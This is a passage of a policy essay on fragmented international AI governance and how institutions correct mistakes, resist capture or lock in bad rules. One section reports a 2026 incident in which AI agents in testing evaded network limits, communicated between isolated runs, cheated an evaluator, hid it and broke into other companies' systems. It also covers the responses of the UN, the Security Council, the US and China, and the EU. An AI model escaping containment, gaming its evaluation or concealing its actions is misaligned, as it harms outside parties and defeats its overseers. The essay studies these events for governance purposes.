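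Policy documents show what officials want, but they are weak evidence of whether a person in Jakarta or Nairobi can get a bad decision reversed. Governments can also agree on accountability in general and still disagree about whether a company must report an AI agent that escapes from a test.

Turbov argues that the bodies reached similar priorities independently because they faced similar problems. But he also notes that the OECD principles had become a reference point for the G20 and for national strategies by 2024, so some of the agreement may come from copying. Copying saves effort but also spreads mistakes, so the parts of a regime complex are more likely to fail together if they all start from the same template.

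Turbov warns that people judge later proposals against early frameworks, and that some options disappear as institutions become harder to change. He means this as a reason for Western governments to take part now. It also shows that lock-in does not require a central agency. A hundred institutions can become attached to the same early idea, and then nobody has the authority to change it for all of them.

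On 21 September 2026, OpenAI called for the United States to lead a coalition to coordinate AI standards (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Such a coalition could build on the national safety institutes, which already employ people who can test advanced models. It could also start without waiting for China or the full UN membership. But it would be on American terms, and China and its partners might respond by writing their own standards.

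### Duplication, rival blocs and the cost of taking part

A small country that wanted to follow AI governance in 2026 would have needed officials in Geneva and Shanghai in July, New York in September and Barbados in November, and they would also have had to read the Paris Call and the OECD's work. Large AI companies can afford this more easily than many governments. The 2026 calendar fits the prediction by Cihon and colleagues that extra institutions would burden poor states most.

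A single forum would cost less to attend than several, but poorer states have not always had a seat in the important forums. Kenya was the only African founder of the safety institutes' network, and no African or Latin American country belongs to the G7. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists 10 African and 12 Asian countries among WAICO's founders, along with Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. For some of these governments, an additional body may be the easiest way to gain any influence.

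WAICO could also become the centre of a rival bloc. The United States is not a member, and China was not among the founders of the safety institutes' network. So the two countries with the most advanced AI belong to different technical groups, and each group might develop its own tests. The blocs are not completely separate yet. Brazil, which endorses the OECD principles, also joined WAICO, and Guterres attended the signing and spoke warmly of the new organisation.

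Governments can use complaints about duplication for their own purposes. According to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, Russia has long argued that AI work in the UN Security Council would duplicate the work of other UN bodies, such as the expert group on autonomous weapons. This is partly true. But Russia has a veto in the Council, and it also told the Council that each state should decide its own controls (Shang and Tan 2026, in Chinese, for the news agency Xinhua). Moving the subject to bodies with less authority would suit that position.

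The UN forum is open to everyone, but decisions there are hard to reach. The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 after months of consultations, and its co-chairs published an 18-page summary in September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the difficulty as getting all countries past "the lowest common denominator". The next session, on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to produce common understandings on the most important topics, but AI companies will probably have replaced their best models more than once by then.

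### The agents that left their test environments

The Dialogue met in the same month that AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company, a direct test of how well all these bodies notice and correct a mistake. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around limits on their network access. They exchanged messages between runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and no human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a study of the case by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

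*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had been involved in an earlier incident in May at RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported four cases in which its models had reached real outside systems during similar tests.

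The mistake was partly technical, since the companies' barriers failed. The rules were also at fault, because they let each company decide how to contain its tests while other people bore part of the risk. The table shows how each body responded and what it had the power to require.

| Who | When in 2026 | What they did | What they could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From July | Investigated and published accounts | OpenAI could stop or change its own tests |
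| METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | By September | Investigated independently | Nothing |
| UN Scientific Panel | 21 September | Published a brief on the incident | Nothing |
| UN Security Council | 23 September | Heard from the panel's co-chair and three company heads | Binding measures, unless one of five members uses its veto |
| United States and China | September | Agreed to set up a channel for incidents | Each can regulate its own companies |
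| Paris Call signatories | November | Promised shared alerts about serious incidents | Nothing |
| European Commission | October to December | Questioned the companies and planned investigations | Fines and limits on sales, if EU law covers the tests |

Most of what the public knows came from the companies. The UN panel had to rely on their disclosures, METR's investigation and existing research, because it has no inspectors and no right to see company records. It still published its brief quickly, about two months after the break-in. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's secretariat does not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. A government that disliked the brief therefore had no formal way to block it.

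The panel concluded that companies had neglected basic security, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. It wrote that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

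In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel's brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a puzzle about the models. They say it neglects corporate liability, a tested way of making companies pay for harm, and they criticise the panel as opaque. The panel did acknowledge the security failures, so it didn't entirely excuse the companies. But the diagnosis matters because people who blame the training will ask for research, when they could ask a court for damages now if they blamed the company.

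The panel could not have recommended either remedy, because the General Assembly told it to inform policy but not prescribe it. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar dangers and left the choice to governments. The ozone treaty's expert panels were also advisory, but they reported to a yearly meeting that could tighten a limit for every member, while the AI panel reports to a Dialogue that has no such limits.

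### Two days later at the Security Council

The Security Council was the only UN body that could have ordered governments to act, but its meeting on 23 September was a briefing, with no proposal to vote on. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and the panel's co-chair, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. He said the agents had taken actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human".

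Altman and Amodei supported incident reporting too, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei also suggested narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for governments to check each other's compliance. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted to require companies to share complete records of their agents' actions. These records would help outsiders find a pattern that one company had missed, though companies would object that sharing them would expose trade secrets and security holes.

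The head of the company responsible, the head of the company it had harmed and the UN's leading scientific adviser all wanted better reporting. But the Council still had no agreed text to build on, and two of its permanent members, the United States and Russia, opposed moving authority over AI to the international level. France wanted governments to write common rules through the UN. The meeting drew very high-level attention to the problem but did not oblige anyone to report future incidents.

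### The line between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel during a three-day summit in Washington that ended on 25 September, according to Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In describing the channel, the White House referred to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, instead of artificial intelligence, while the Chinese State Council referred to "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements and treats the terms as equivalent. Officials will still need to agree on which events justify a call.

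On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China would share testing methods and be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't say who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

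The channel could do a lot of good in the worst cases. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before such a crisis. Cole made a similar point about climate talks.

A warning channel between Washington and Beijing would have done little about the incidents of mid-2026. The victims included Hugging Face and the Australian government, and anyone outside the two governments would still have to find out some other way. The channel also depends on good reporting at home, because the American government can't warn anyone about an escaped agent until the company tells it.

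The Paris Call might eventually help a few more countries. Its signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts and outside testing "where appropriate," The Next Web reported in November. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### Europe's power to investigate

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. This was about five months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Of all the bodies that responded, the Commission came closest to using real power over a company.

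The investigations may fail if the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests, as some lawyers argue. The exemption makes sense for research that stays in the laboratory, because a regulator has little reason to inspect something that nobody can buy and that harms nobody. But the agents showed that a model can do harm before it is released. If the lawyers are right, a decision against the companies might not survive in court, and the EU's legislators would have to amend the Act to cover dangerous tests.

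The EU can act without a UN resolution, just as it didn't need the UN carbon board's permission to refuse HFC-23 credits. This is an advantage of having several centres of authority. But the EU can only set conditions for companies that want to sell there. A developer with no European customers could run the same test with much less to fear from the EU.

By 5 December, governments and the public knew far more about escaped agents than they had in May. Two governments had agreed to warn each other, some companies had promised alerts, and a regulator was preparing to act. None of these steps yet required a company to keep its test agents away from other people's computers.

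### Conflict, coordination and gaps

Cihon and colleagues wanted somebody to monitor whether the institutions in a fragmented regime conflict, coordinate or fill gaps. The Global Dialogue could do this, since every UN member can attend, but its first two sessions last two days each and are ten months apart.

Direct conflicts between rules are still uncommon, mainly because there are so few binding rules. They are most likely to arise over standards. If an American-led coalition and WAICO each wrote tests for dangerous abilities, a model could pass one and fail the other, and its developer would cite the passing result. Different tests can give equivalent protection, as Turbov would argue, but someone would have to run both on the same models to check, and neither bloc has much reason to let the other's experts do so.

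The bodies share information reasonably well. The UN panel used METR's findings, and its co-chair explained them to the Security Council two days after the brief came out. They coordinate action much less well. Between September and November, officials and executives proposed or promised incident alerts in at least three places (the Security Council, the US–China talks and the Paris Call), but nothing guarantees that an alert in one will reach the others. In McGinnis's terms, the arrangement is becoming proto-polycentric in how people share knowledge but remains fragmented in how they use authority. Some overlap is useful because a second channel can carry a warning that the first one missed, but only if people use the same words for the same events.

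The OECD published a definition of AI incidents in 2024. More than two years later, Bengio was still asking the Security Council for a common one. So the expertise and a suitable body already existed. Governments could have adopted the OECD's definition, but nobody could make them or the companies use it.

New bodies fill some gaps. The US–China channel connects two countries that the safety institutes' network does not, and WAICO gives a seat to states that the G7 leaves out. Military AI remains poorly covered, because the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI deals only with civilian uses and the Council of Europe convention exempts national defence. The promise Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen touches on military AI, but it covers only two countries. The UN panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern. A reporting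 system that covered all the leading developers would address that, but governments have only parts of one so far. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers in a country outside these arrangements, that country would probably have to wait for the company or its home government to explain what happened.

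## Which arrangement is easier to correct

Five months without a binding rule on escaped AI agents is short by the standards of international governance. The table compares the main cases on the four steps of correction: noticing a mistake, agreeing on a change, putting it into force and getting people to follow it. The last column shows the time from the year somebody publicly raised the problem to the year a new rule first applied.

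| Mistake, and who governed it | Noticed | Agreed | In force | Followed | Years from discovery to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC limits too weak (ozone treaty) | 1988, by scientists | 1990 | 1991, for every party | Almost completely | 3 |
| HFCs left uncontrolled (ozone treaty) | 2009, by scientists and two island states | 2016 | 2019, for countries that ratify | World use began to fall in 2024 | 10 |
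| Overpaid HFC-23 credits (UN carbon board) | 2007, by a researcher | 2011 | 2011, but existing projects kept their old terms | Hardly tested once the EU stopped accepting the credits | Nearly 5, longer for existing projects |
| The same credits (EU, acting alone) | 2007 | 2011 | 2013 | Yes, in the EU's own market | 6 |
| Limit on exporting copied medicines (WTO) | 2001, by African governments | 2003 as a waiver, 2005 as an amendment | 2003 and 2017 | One successful use | 2 for the waiver, 15 for the amendment |
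| Inspectors saw only declared sites (IAEA) | 1991, after a war | 1997 | Country by country; 73% of the states concerned by 2024 | Iran stopped in 2021 | 6 to agree; unfinished after 33 |
| Appeal court closed (WTO, then a substitute court) | 2019, by everyone | 2020, by 16 members | 2020, for those members | 35 participants by 2026 | Under 1 for participants; no remedy for the rest |
| Climate pledges too weak (Paris Agreement) | Every year, by UNEP | Not needed, since each government can act alone | No common change | Most governments have not done enough | No remedy after 11 |
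| AI agents escaping from tests (many bodies) | 2026, by companies | Promises of alerts only | Nothing binding | Too early to tell | No remedy after 5 months |

Choosing the starting years involves some judgement. Scientists already knew in the 1980s that refrigerants warm the climate, and counting from then would add at least 20 years to the HFC figure.

### Same members, different procedures

The number of bodies that govern an issue is a poor guide to how long a correction takes, because single organisations appear at both the fast and slow ends of the table. The ozone treaty's members tightened their CFC limits in three years, while the IAEA's members have spent more than 30 years on their inspection rules.

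The procedure for changing a rule is a better guide to how quickly it can be corrected, because in two cases the same governments used two procedures. The ozone treaty's 1990 adjustments took effect in under nine months, while the amendment from the same meeting took about 26 months. WTO members took less than two years to correct the medicine rule by waiver and 15 years to do so by amendment. Part of the WTO gap arose because the waiver had made the amendment much less urgent. Even so, both cases suggest that separate ratification by each country slows a change after governments have agreed on it.

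But a procedure only determines how fast willing governments can act. The IAEA's members have used the same amendment rule for every enlargement of their board, yet two enlargements came into force within about three years and another has been pending since 1999. Under the Paris Agreement, a government can strengthen its pledge without anyone's approval, and most still haven't done enough.

Having several bodies helps more with noticing mistakes than with correcting them. Warnings usually came from outside the body that controlled the rule. An independent researcher raised the alarm about the carbon credits, an American agency's monitoring stations detected the illegal CFC-11, and local fishers warned about the Newfoundland cod. Outsiders can also repair a rule for themselves when the central body is stuck, as the EU did with the credits and the substitute court's members did with trade appeals.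 Both repairs applied only to those willing to adopt them, and both relied on something the central body had already built.

These few famous cases are not a random sample. The ozone treaty may also make central regimes look easier to correct than they usually are, because the leading governments largely agreed about CFCs and a few companies could sell substitutes.

### How international organisations end

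Governments can also correct a bad institution by closing it and starting again. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that of 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015, at an average age of 23. All 561 had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Many scholars had expected closures to be rare, since a new organisation is hard to negotiate and officials fight to keep their jobs.

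Governments replaced 61 of the defunct organisations with a successor, dissolved 58, abandoned 48 and merged 40 into other bodies. Four ended because their founding treaty expired. Excluding replacements and mergers, about one in five of all the organisations studied ended.

The 61 replacements are the most relevant to correction. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that governments may replace an organization to get around members who can veto its reform, though she did not test this. The creation of the WTO fits her suggestion, because the United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement, which forced others to accept the new package.

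The kind of body that many people want for AI seems the least likely to be replaced. Organisations with worldwide membership were much less likely to end than regional ones, and European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. Technical and scientific bodies also lasted well. Of the 19 technical organisations that existed at the start of the First World War, 17 survived it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks the first organisation in a field may gain a lasting advantage by setting standards that later ones have to follow. A global AI agency with technical duties would share these features, so its founders should not count on somebody replacing it if it turns out badly. Its security duties might make it more fragile, since governments tend to close security organisations without replacing them.

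An organisation can also stay open without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations set up to free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. Gray estimated how much each organisation's members should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a shared language. Gray counted an organisation as alive if it was active and its members traded at least that much, and as a *zombie* if it was active but they traded less. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

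Cihon and colleagues feared an AI body that neither works nor collapses, and Gray's figures suggest that this outcome is common. The measure is rough, though, because trade figures miss other achievements. The West African group ECOWAS achieved little in trade but became an effective peacekeeper.

Gray explains the differences mainly by whether an organisation can attract good staff and let them act without constant political control. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, for example, struggled to fill senior posts after conditions worsened in Georgetown, Guyana, where it is based. Gray also expects similar organisations to weaken one another by competing for the same people. This is a real danger for overlapping AI bodies, because few specialists can test advanced models and companies also compete for them.

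### Whether flexible organisations last longer

If flexible rules help organisations adapt, flexible organisations should survive longer. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) tested this on 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014, most drawn at random from each region and policy field. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had ceased to exist, 16 had been replaced and 9 had joined another organisation.

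Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff were much less likely to die. Only four did, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc. Clauses on withdrawal, amendment and expiry made no clear difference to survival, and the number of rival organisations in the same field had no significant effect.

This is limited evidence against sunset clauses because Debre and Dijkstra combined them with amendment procedures in a single yes-or-no measure, so they could not isolate the effect of sunset clauses. About three-quarters of the organisations had the common flexibility clauses, which left few without them for comparison. The finding on staff is also uncertain. Exact numbers were missing for 50 organisations, mostly ones that had failed, and Debre and Dijkstra classed these as small unless the literature suggested a large staff. Poor records could therefore make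 small organisations look more fragile than they were. Governments may also hire more staff for organisations they already intend to keep.

Organisations that allowed majority votes were at high risk of dying in their early years, but after about ten years they were more likely to survive than those that required consensus. Of the 60 with majority voting, 12 died, at an average age of about 15. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that stable voting coalitions eventually form and prevent deadlock.

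Parts of a major organisation often survive its closure. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major organisations that had ended and found that 21 had passed legal arrangements or assets to other institutions. The International Refugee Organization, for instance, shaped the UN refugee agency that followed it. A successor can inherit bad rules this way as well as useful expertise.

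None of these studies measured how long an organisation took to correct a mistake or whether its rules were good. Survival is weak evidence of quality, as Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge. An organisation may survive because it adapts well or because nobody can get rid of it, and it may close because it failed or because it finished its work.

### Jefferson's expiry date and Madison's reply

Two founders of the United States, Thomas Jefferson and James Madison, argued about the moral question of whether founders may bind later generations at all. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, sent from Paris that September, Jefferson began with the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but do not own it outright. If a man could burden his land with unlimited debts, he reasoned, he could spend the income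 of several generations to come, and the land would then belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same held for a whole society, since its rights were only the sum of its members' rights.

Jefferson calculated from French mortality tables that half of the people over 21 at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most of the adults who had made a decision would be gone. He concluded that every public debt, law and constitution should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force and not of right".

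Jefferson argued that a law that expires is easier to manage than one that somebody has to repeal. The power to repeal laws would leave later generations just as free as if the laws expired, he wrote, only if a majority could always get its way fairly. In practice, he thought, it can't, because people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. At the WTO, for example, 132 members want to fill the appeal court's vacancies, but a single member can stop them.

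Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* in February 1790. He feared that a constitution with an expiry date would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage new factions and risk a period with no government. He also warned that if ordinary laws lapsed, property rights would lapse with them. Property would lose value as the date approached, and shrewd people would profit from the confusion.

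Madison also disputed the principle. He argued that the living may have a natural right to the earth in its original state, but they also enjoy improvements made by the dead and owe something in return. Some debts serve both the living and the unborn, such as those taken on to repel a conquest, whose evils would last for generations. Others mainly benefit later generations, and he thought the United States' debt at the time might be one of them. In his view, the burdens passed on should not exceed the benefits.

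He added that without *tacit assent*, meaning consent inferred because nobody objects, no law could bind people who came of age after it passed. But he still hoped lawmakers would keep Jefferson's idea in view as "a salutary curb" on unjust burdens for their successors.

Madison's comparison of burdens and benefits helps in judging AI rules. A limit that prevents a catastrophe resembles his example of a debt taken on to repel a conquest, since later generations bear some of the burden but also receive the protection. A rule that mainly preserves the lead of today's companies is more like Jefferson's king, who borrows for a feast and leaves his grandchildren the bill. Tacit assent is a weaker argument for international rules, because silence is little evidence of consent when objecting changes nothing or leaving means giving up too much. Under the draft treaty against superintelligence, for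 example, a country would have to give up its large chip clusters before it could leave.

Jefferson's 19 years would be far too long for most technical rules on AI. He based the term on when the people who made a rule would be dead, but their knowledge of AI would be out of date long before then.

### An institution nobody can change and a disaster nobody can reverse

If later governments can easily correct a rule, they can also easily dismantle it, as the 2018 loosening of the ozone controls showed on a small scale. How difficult founders want to make such changes will depend on whether they worry more about careless successors or about their own mistakes.

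Getting locked into an institution that nobody can change could be a permanent loss, and so could a disaster that a weak institution failed to prevent. Strong powers and high barriers to amendment reduce the risk of disaster if the original rule is right, but they increase the risk of lock-in. Weak powers and easy exit do the opposite.

Governments have ended more than 200 international organisations, which offers some reassurance about lock-in. But the large ones in Debre and Dijkstra's sample mostly ended after enormous shocks, such as the Second World War and the collapse of the Soviet bloc. Past organisations also left room for rivals, withdrawal and independent research. A world laboratory with a legal monopoly on advanced AI would leave much less, so it could be more permanent than past organisations were.

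A disaster that killed everyone would prevent correction more completely than any institution could. This is the best argument for accepting rigid rules, but it applies to very few of them. People can repair a bad rule on privacy or labelling, for example, after it has done harm. Someone who wants lasting power can claim that only a permanent authority will prevent catastrophe, so that claim needs evidence that outsiders can check.

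### One alarm or three barriers

Whether several bodies protect people better than one depends on how their work fits together. Suppose a single agency misses a certain danger with probability 0.2, while three smaller bodies, which have fewer experts, each miss it with probability 0.3. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured such probabilities for AI.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Probability of failure |
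|---|---|---|
| One agency | Assumed | 0.2 |
| Three independent bodies, and one alarm is enough | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.027 |
| Three independent bodies, and all must hold | 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) | 0.657 |
| Three bodies that rely on the same evidence | All succeed or fail together | 0.3 |

The three weaker bodies do far better than the single agency if one alarm is enough, but far worse if each guards a different route the danger could take. To match the agency in the second case, each body would have to cut its probability of failure from 0.3 to about 0.07.

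Shared evidence removes most of the advantage of extra alarms. If the three bodies rely on the same evidence more than about 63% of the time and otherwise work independently, the single agency does better. The AI bodies of 2026 had this weakness, because the UN panel relied on company disclosures and METR's investigation for its account of the escaped agents.

Having more bodies also means more false alarms. If each of the three bodies independently raises a false alarm with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one is 0.271, and a company might have to stop a harmless project as a result. Even a correct alarm prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it, as the Newfoundland fishers found.

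Economists have studied the same difference in *public goods*, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay for them. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) shows that the total supply of a public good can depend on a single contribution rather than the sum of them all. Supply equals the smallest contribution under a *weakest-link* rule, as with the strength of a chain, and the largest under a *best-shot* rule, as when one success is enough for everybody. Containing a dangerous AI model is close to the weakest-link case, and discovering that it is dangerous is close to the best-shot case.

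Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply a best-shot good, where one person's success is enough for everyone, more severely than an ordinary public good, because everyone is tempted to leave the work to somebody else. Undersupply is less severe than for an ordinary public good when the good is weakest-link, meaning the smallest contribution sets the level for all, because a person who does less also loses protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in turn and found the pattern the theory predicts.

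Many overlapping bodies can be very good at noticing mistakes, but each has a reason to let another pay for the monitoring. For example, governments have left gaps in the network that measures refrigerant gases, even though every country benefits from it.

Containment has a different problem because it is a weakest-link good. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, describes such goods as those that depend on "the states that contribute the least". If such a state wants to do its part but lacks the skill or money, others can help it. But an AI developer may gain enough from winning a race to accept a risk that other people would refuse. Hirshleifer's more hopeful result gives little reassurance in that case, because the weakest link values the protection less than everyone else does.

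### Tools for revision and what they cost

A sunset clause requires whoever wants to keep a rule to get it renewed, so it suits emergency powers and privileges such as the pesticide exemptions better than safety limits. Founders can protect a safety limit by letting a majority renew it, or by making permissions expire while the ban remains. Madison's worry about uncertainty still applies, because a company may not invest in monitoring equipment for a rule that could soon lapse. A government may also refuse to give up a dangerous technology unless its rivals stay bound too, as they do under the permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty.

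Scheduled reviews keep a rule in force while people look for mistakes. They work well when experts report beforehand and the meeting can change the rule, as under the ozone treaty. If the meeting lacks that power, governments can keep holding reviews without changing anything, as with the nuclear treaty's recent conferences. Every review also takes time from small delegations.

Majority adjustment is the fastest of these tools for changing a rule that binds everyone. But governments must agree in advance to obey decisions they oppose, and powerful ones may refuse to join or may leave after losing a vote. That might help explain why organisations with majority voting were fragile in their early years. A majority can also weaken a good rule. Founders could require a larger majority to loosen a safety limit than to tighten it, but a limit that proved too strict would then be harder to fix.

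Exit rights protect members from an institution they cannot change, and the threat of leaving can push the others towards reform. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* examines withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and reports that one departure often makes no difference to an organisation's lifespan, while several increase the risk that it will end. The departure of a region's dominant power can lead to reform and make the organisation stronger. But the threat of leaving gives large states more influence than small ones, since the others have more to lose if a large state goes. With a weakest-link danger, even one departure may leave the remaining members no safer than they were before the agreement, if the country that leaves is home to the least careful developer.

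## Which arrangement is easier to capture

A government can win concessions from an institution by threatening to leave, even if it convinces nobody that it is right. Companies aren't members, so they can't make that threat, but they can lobby, pay advisers and supply the information that officials depend on. Economists have argued that dividing authority among several regulators makes this kind of influence more expensive, but some scholars of international law and politics argue that dividing authority helps whoever is already strong.

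### How a second regulator can spoil a secret deal

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) presents the best-known model of the economists' argument, and *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) explains it in words. In the model, a government wants to pay a company no more than its work costs, but only the company knows its costs. A company with low costs can claim high ones and keep the difference, which economists call an *information rent*. The government hires a regulator to find out the company's true costs.

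A regulator who discovers that a company's costs are low can report this or stay silent in return for a share of the rent. Preventing such a deal costs the public something, because the government has to either reward honesty at least as well as the company would reward silence or offer the company a less generous contract so that there is less rent to share.

If two regulators have the same evidence, a report from either one eliminates the company's rent, and the company then has no reason to pay the other for silence. Estache and Wren-Lewis (2012), in *Supranational Infrastructure Regulation*, explain that if each knows what the other has found, each expects the other to report it, so bribing either would waste the company's money. If only one has found the evidence, the company can still buy its silence. Dividing the work may help even when regulators don't know what their colleagues have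 seen, because each holds only part of the evidence and can't demand as large a bribe for hiding it.

This argument assumes that the regulators don't collude. Laffont considered that assumption its major weakness, since two regulators who collude perfectly behave like one. He also warned that regulators who supervise each other can easily trade favours. National AI safety institutes that reviewed one another's tests would have that opportunity.

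The model also depends on a government above the regulators that wants the truth and adjusts their rewards to get it. International bodies have only their members above them, and some members may prefer to keep the evidence hidden. Estache and Wren-Lewis describe how a national regulator may conceal information from a supranational one to protect a domestic company that provides jobs and taxes.

So the model is a good argument for having an international inspector check a national regulator's work. Estache and Wren-Lewis think this can help even if the international inspector is just as easy to capture, as long as its information comes from a somewhat independent source. The model is a much weaker argument for a collection of forums that inspect nothing.

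Dividing regulators can also do more harm than good. *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets*, by Fiocco and Scarpa, models two monopolies that sell substitute products. When the regulators know the companies' costs, separate agencies set lower prices than a single agency would, but taxpayers pay so much in subsidies that the single agency is better overall, even though the industry can partly capture it.

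### Why many forums can favour powerful states

Unlike the company in the economists' model, powerful states can often choose their regulator. Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that these states promote fragmentation because it preserves their dominance at a time when open hierarchy looks illegitimate.

Part of their argument is that weak states need to trade votes across issues, because they are numerous and want different things. One might support another's position on military AI in return for help with access to computing power. They can do this in a body that handles both subjects, as members of a national parliament do, but not if each subject has its own treaty and meeting. Separate bodies also let a powerful state threaten to move an issue elsewhere, a threat that a weak state can rarely make. And because the resulting fragmentation looks like an accident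 of history, nobody has to take responsibility for it.

According to Benvenisti and Downs, powerful states keep the system fragmented in four ways: they prefer narrow agreements to broad ones, negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings, avoid creating officials or judges with independent authority, and move to another forum when the current one becomes too responsive to weaker states. Most of the AI bodies of 2026 similarly have narrow tasks, few staff and rare meetings. That doesn't prove that powerful states deliberately kept them weak, because governments that agree on very little also tend to create weak bodies. Benvenisti and Downs accept that much of the early fragmentation after the Second World War was unavoidable.

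The history of medicine patents complicates the argument that vote trading helps weak countries, because drug companies got their rules through the same kind of broad bargain. A forum that covers many issues gives every country more to trade, but the countries with the largest markets have the most to offer.

Drezner (2007), in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, expects the first institution in a field to make outcomes depend more on rules and less on power, but expects too many institutions to reverse this effect. All states can choose the forum that suits them, but great powers can also create new forums and punish those who ignore them. Having many institutions also makes it harder to tell who is breaking the rules, since a government can point to a rule it obeys. In a dispute over genetically modified food, for example, the United States relied on trade law while the European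 Union relied on a biosafety treaty. When two treaties conflict and neither outranks the other, the side with more power to enforce its interpretation has the advantage. Like Cihon and colleagues, Drezner expects the resources needed to follow many institutions to favour rich governments.

Drezner's curve is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured where it turns. One of his examples also shows that powerful states can get their way even within a strong central body. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against the American ban on offshore internet gambling, but it was too small to do much to make the United States comply. Influence by powerful states does not always have bad results, however. Drezner cites evidence that human rights clauses in American and European trade agreements changed governments' behaviour more than UN treaties did.

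In a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, Drezner considered the possibility that competing institutions would each perform better for fear of losing their great-power members. But an institution that fears losing a particular member will improve in ways that member likes. A clear division of labour is more useful. Henning and Pratt point out that it gives governments fewer opportunities to shop around, so several bodies with separate tasks may be harder to play off against one another than several that all claim the same one.

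### What it costs to buy a lax rule

The economists and their critics are describing different situations. An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a lax rule is worth 100 to a company. Winning over a single agency costs 60. Winning over each of three smaller bodies costs 40, because each has fewer staff and less authority.

| Arrangement | Cost of winning | Company's profit |
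|---|---|---|
| One agency | 60 | 40 |
| Three bodies, and the company needs all of them | 120 | −20 |
| Three bodies, and it needs any two | 80 | 20 |
| Three bodies, and it needs only one | 40 | 60 |

If three large markets each required their own safety certificate, a company would need all three, and lobbying wouldn't be worth the money. If one certificate were accepted everywhere, the company would go to the body that was easiest to influence, and lobbying would be cheaper than under a single agency.

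The protection also fails if the company has more to gain. If winning over all three bodies costs 120 and brings in 150, the company still makes a profit of 30. Lobbyists can also reuse their work. If the first body costs 40 but the company can win each of the others for 25 with the same studies and staff, the total is 90, and a gain of 100 covers it. Splitting authority deters companies with modest interests more than it deters those with the most to gain. A charity that can afford to oppose those companies at one body may be unable to follow them to the other two.

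The costs are reversed when a company wants to stop a new rule. If all three bodies must approve a stricter limit, the company needs to win over only one of them, for 40. Requiring everyone's agreement therefore makes strict rules cheap to block, even though it makes lax permits expensive to buy. AI companies, like any industry that starts with few rules, mostly need to block new ones.

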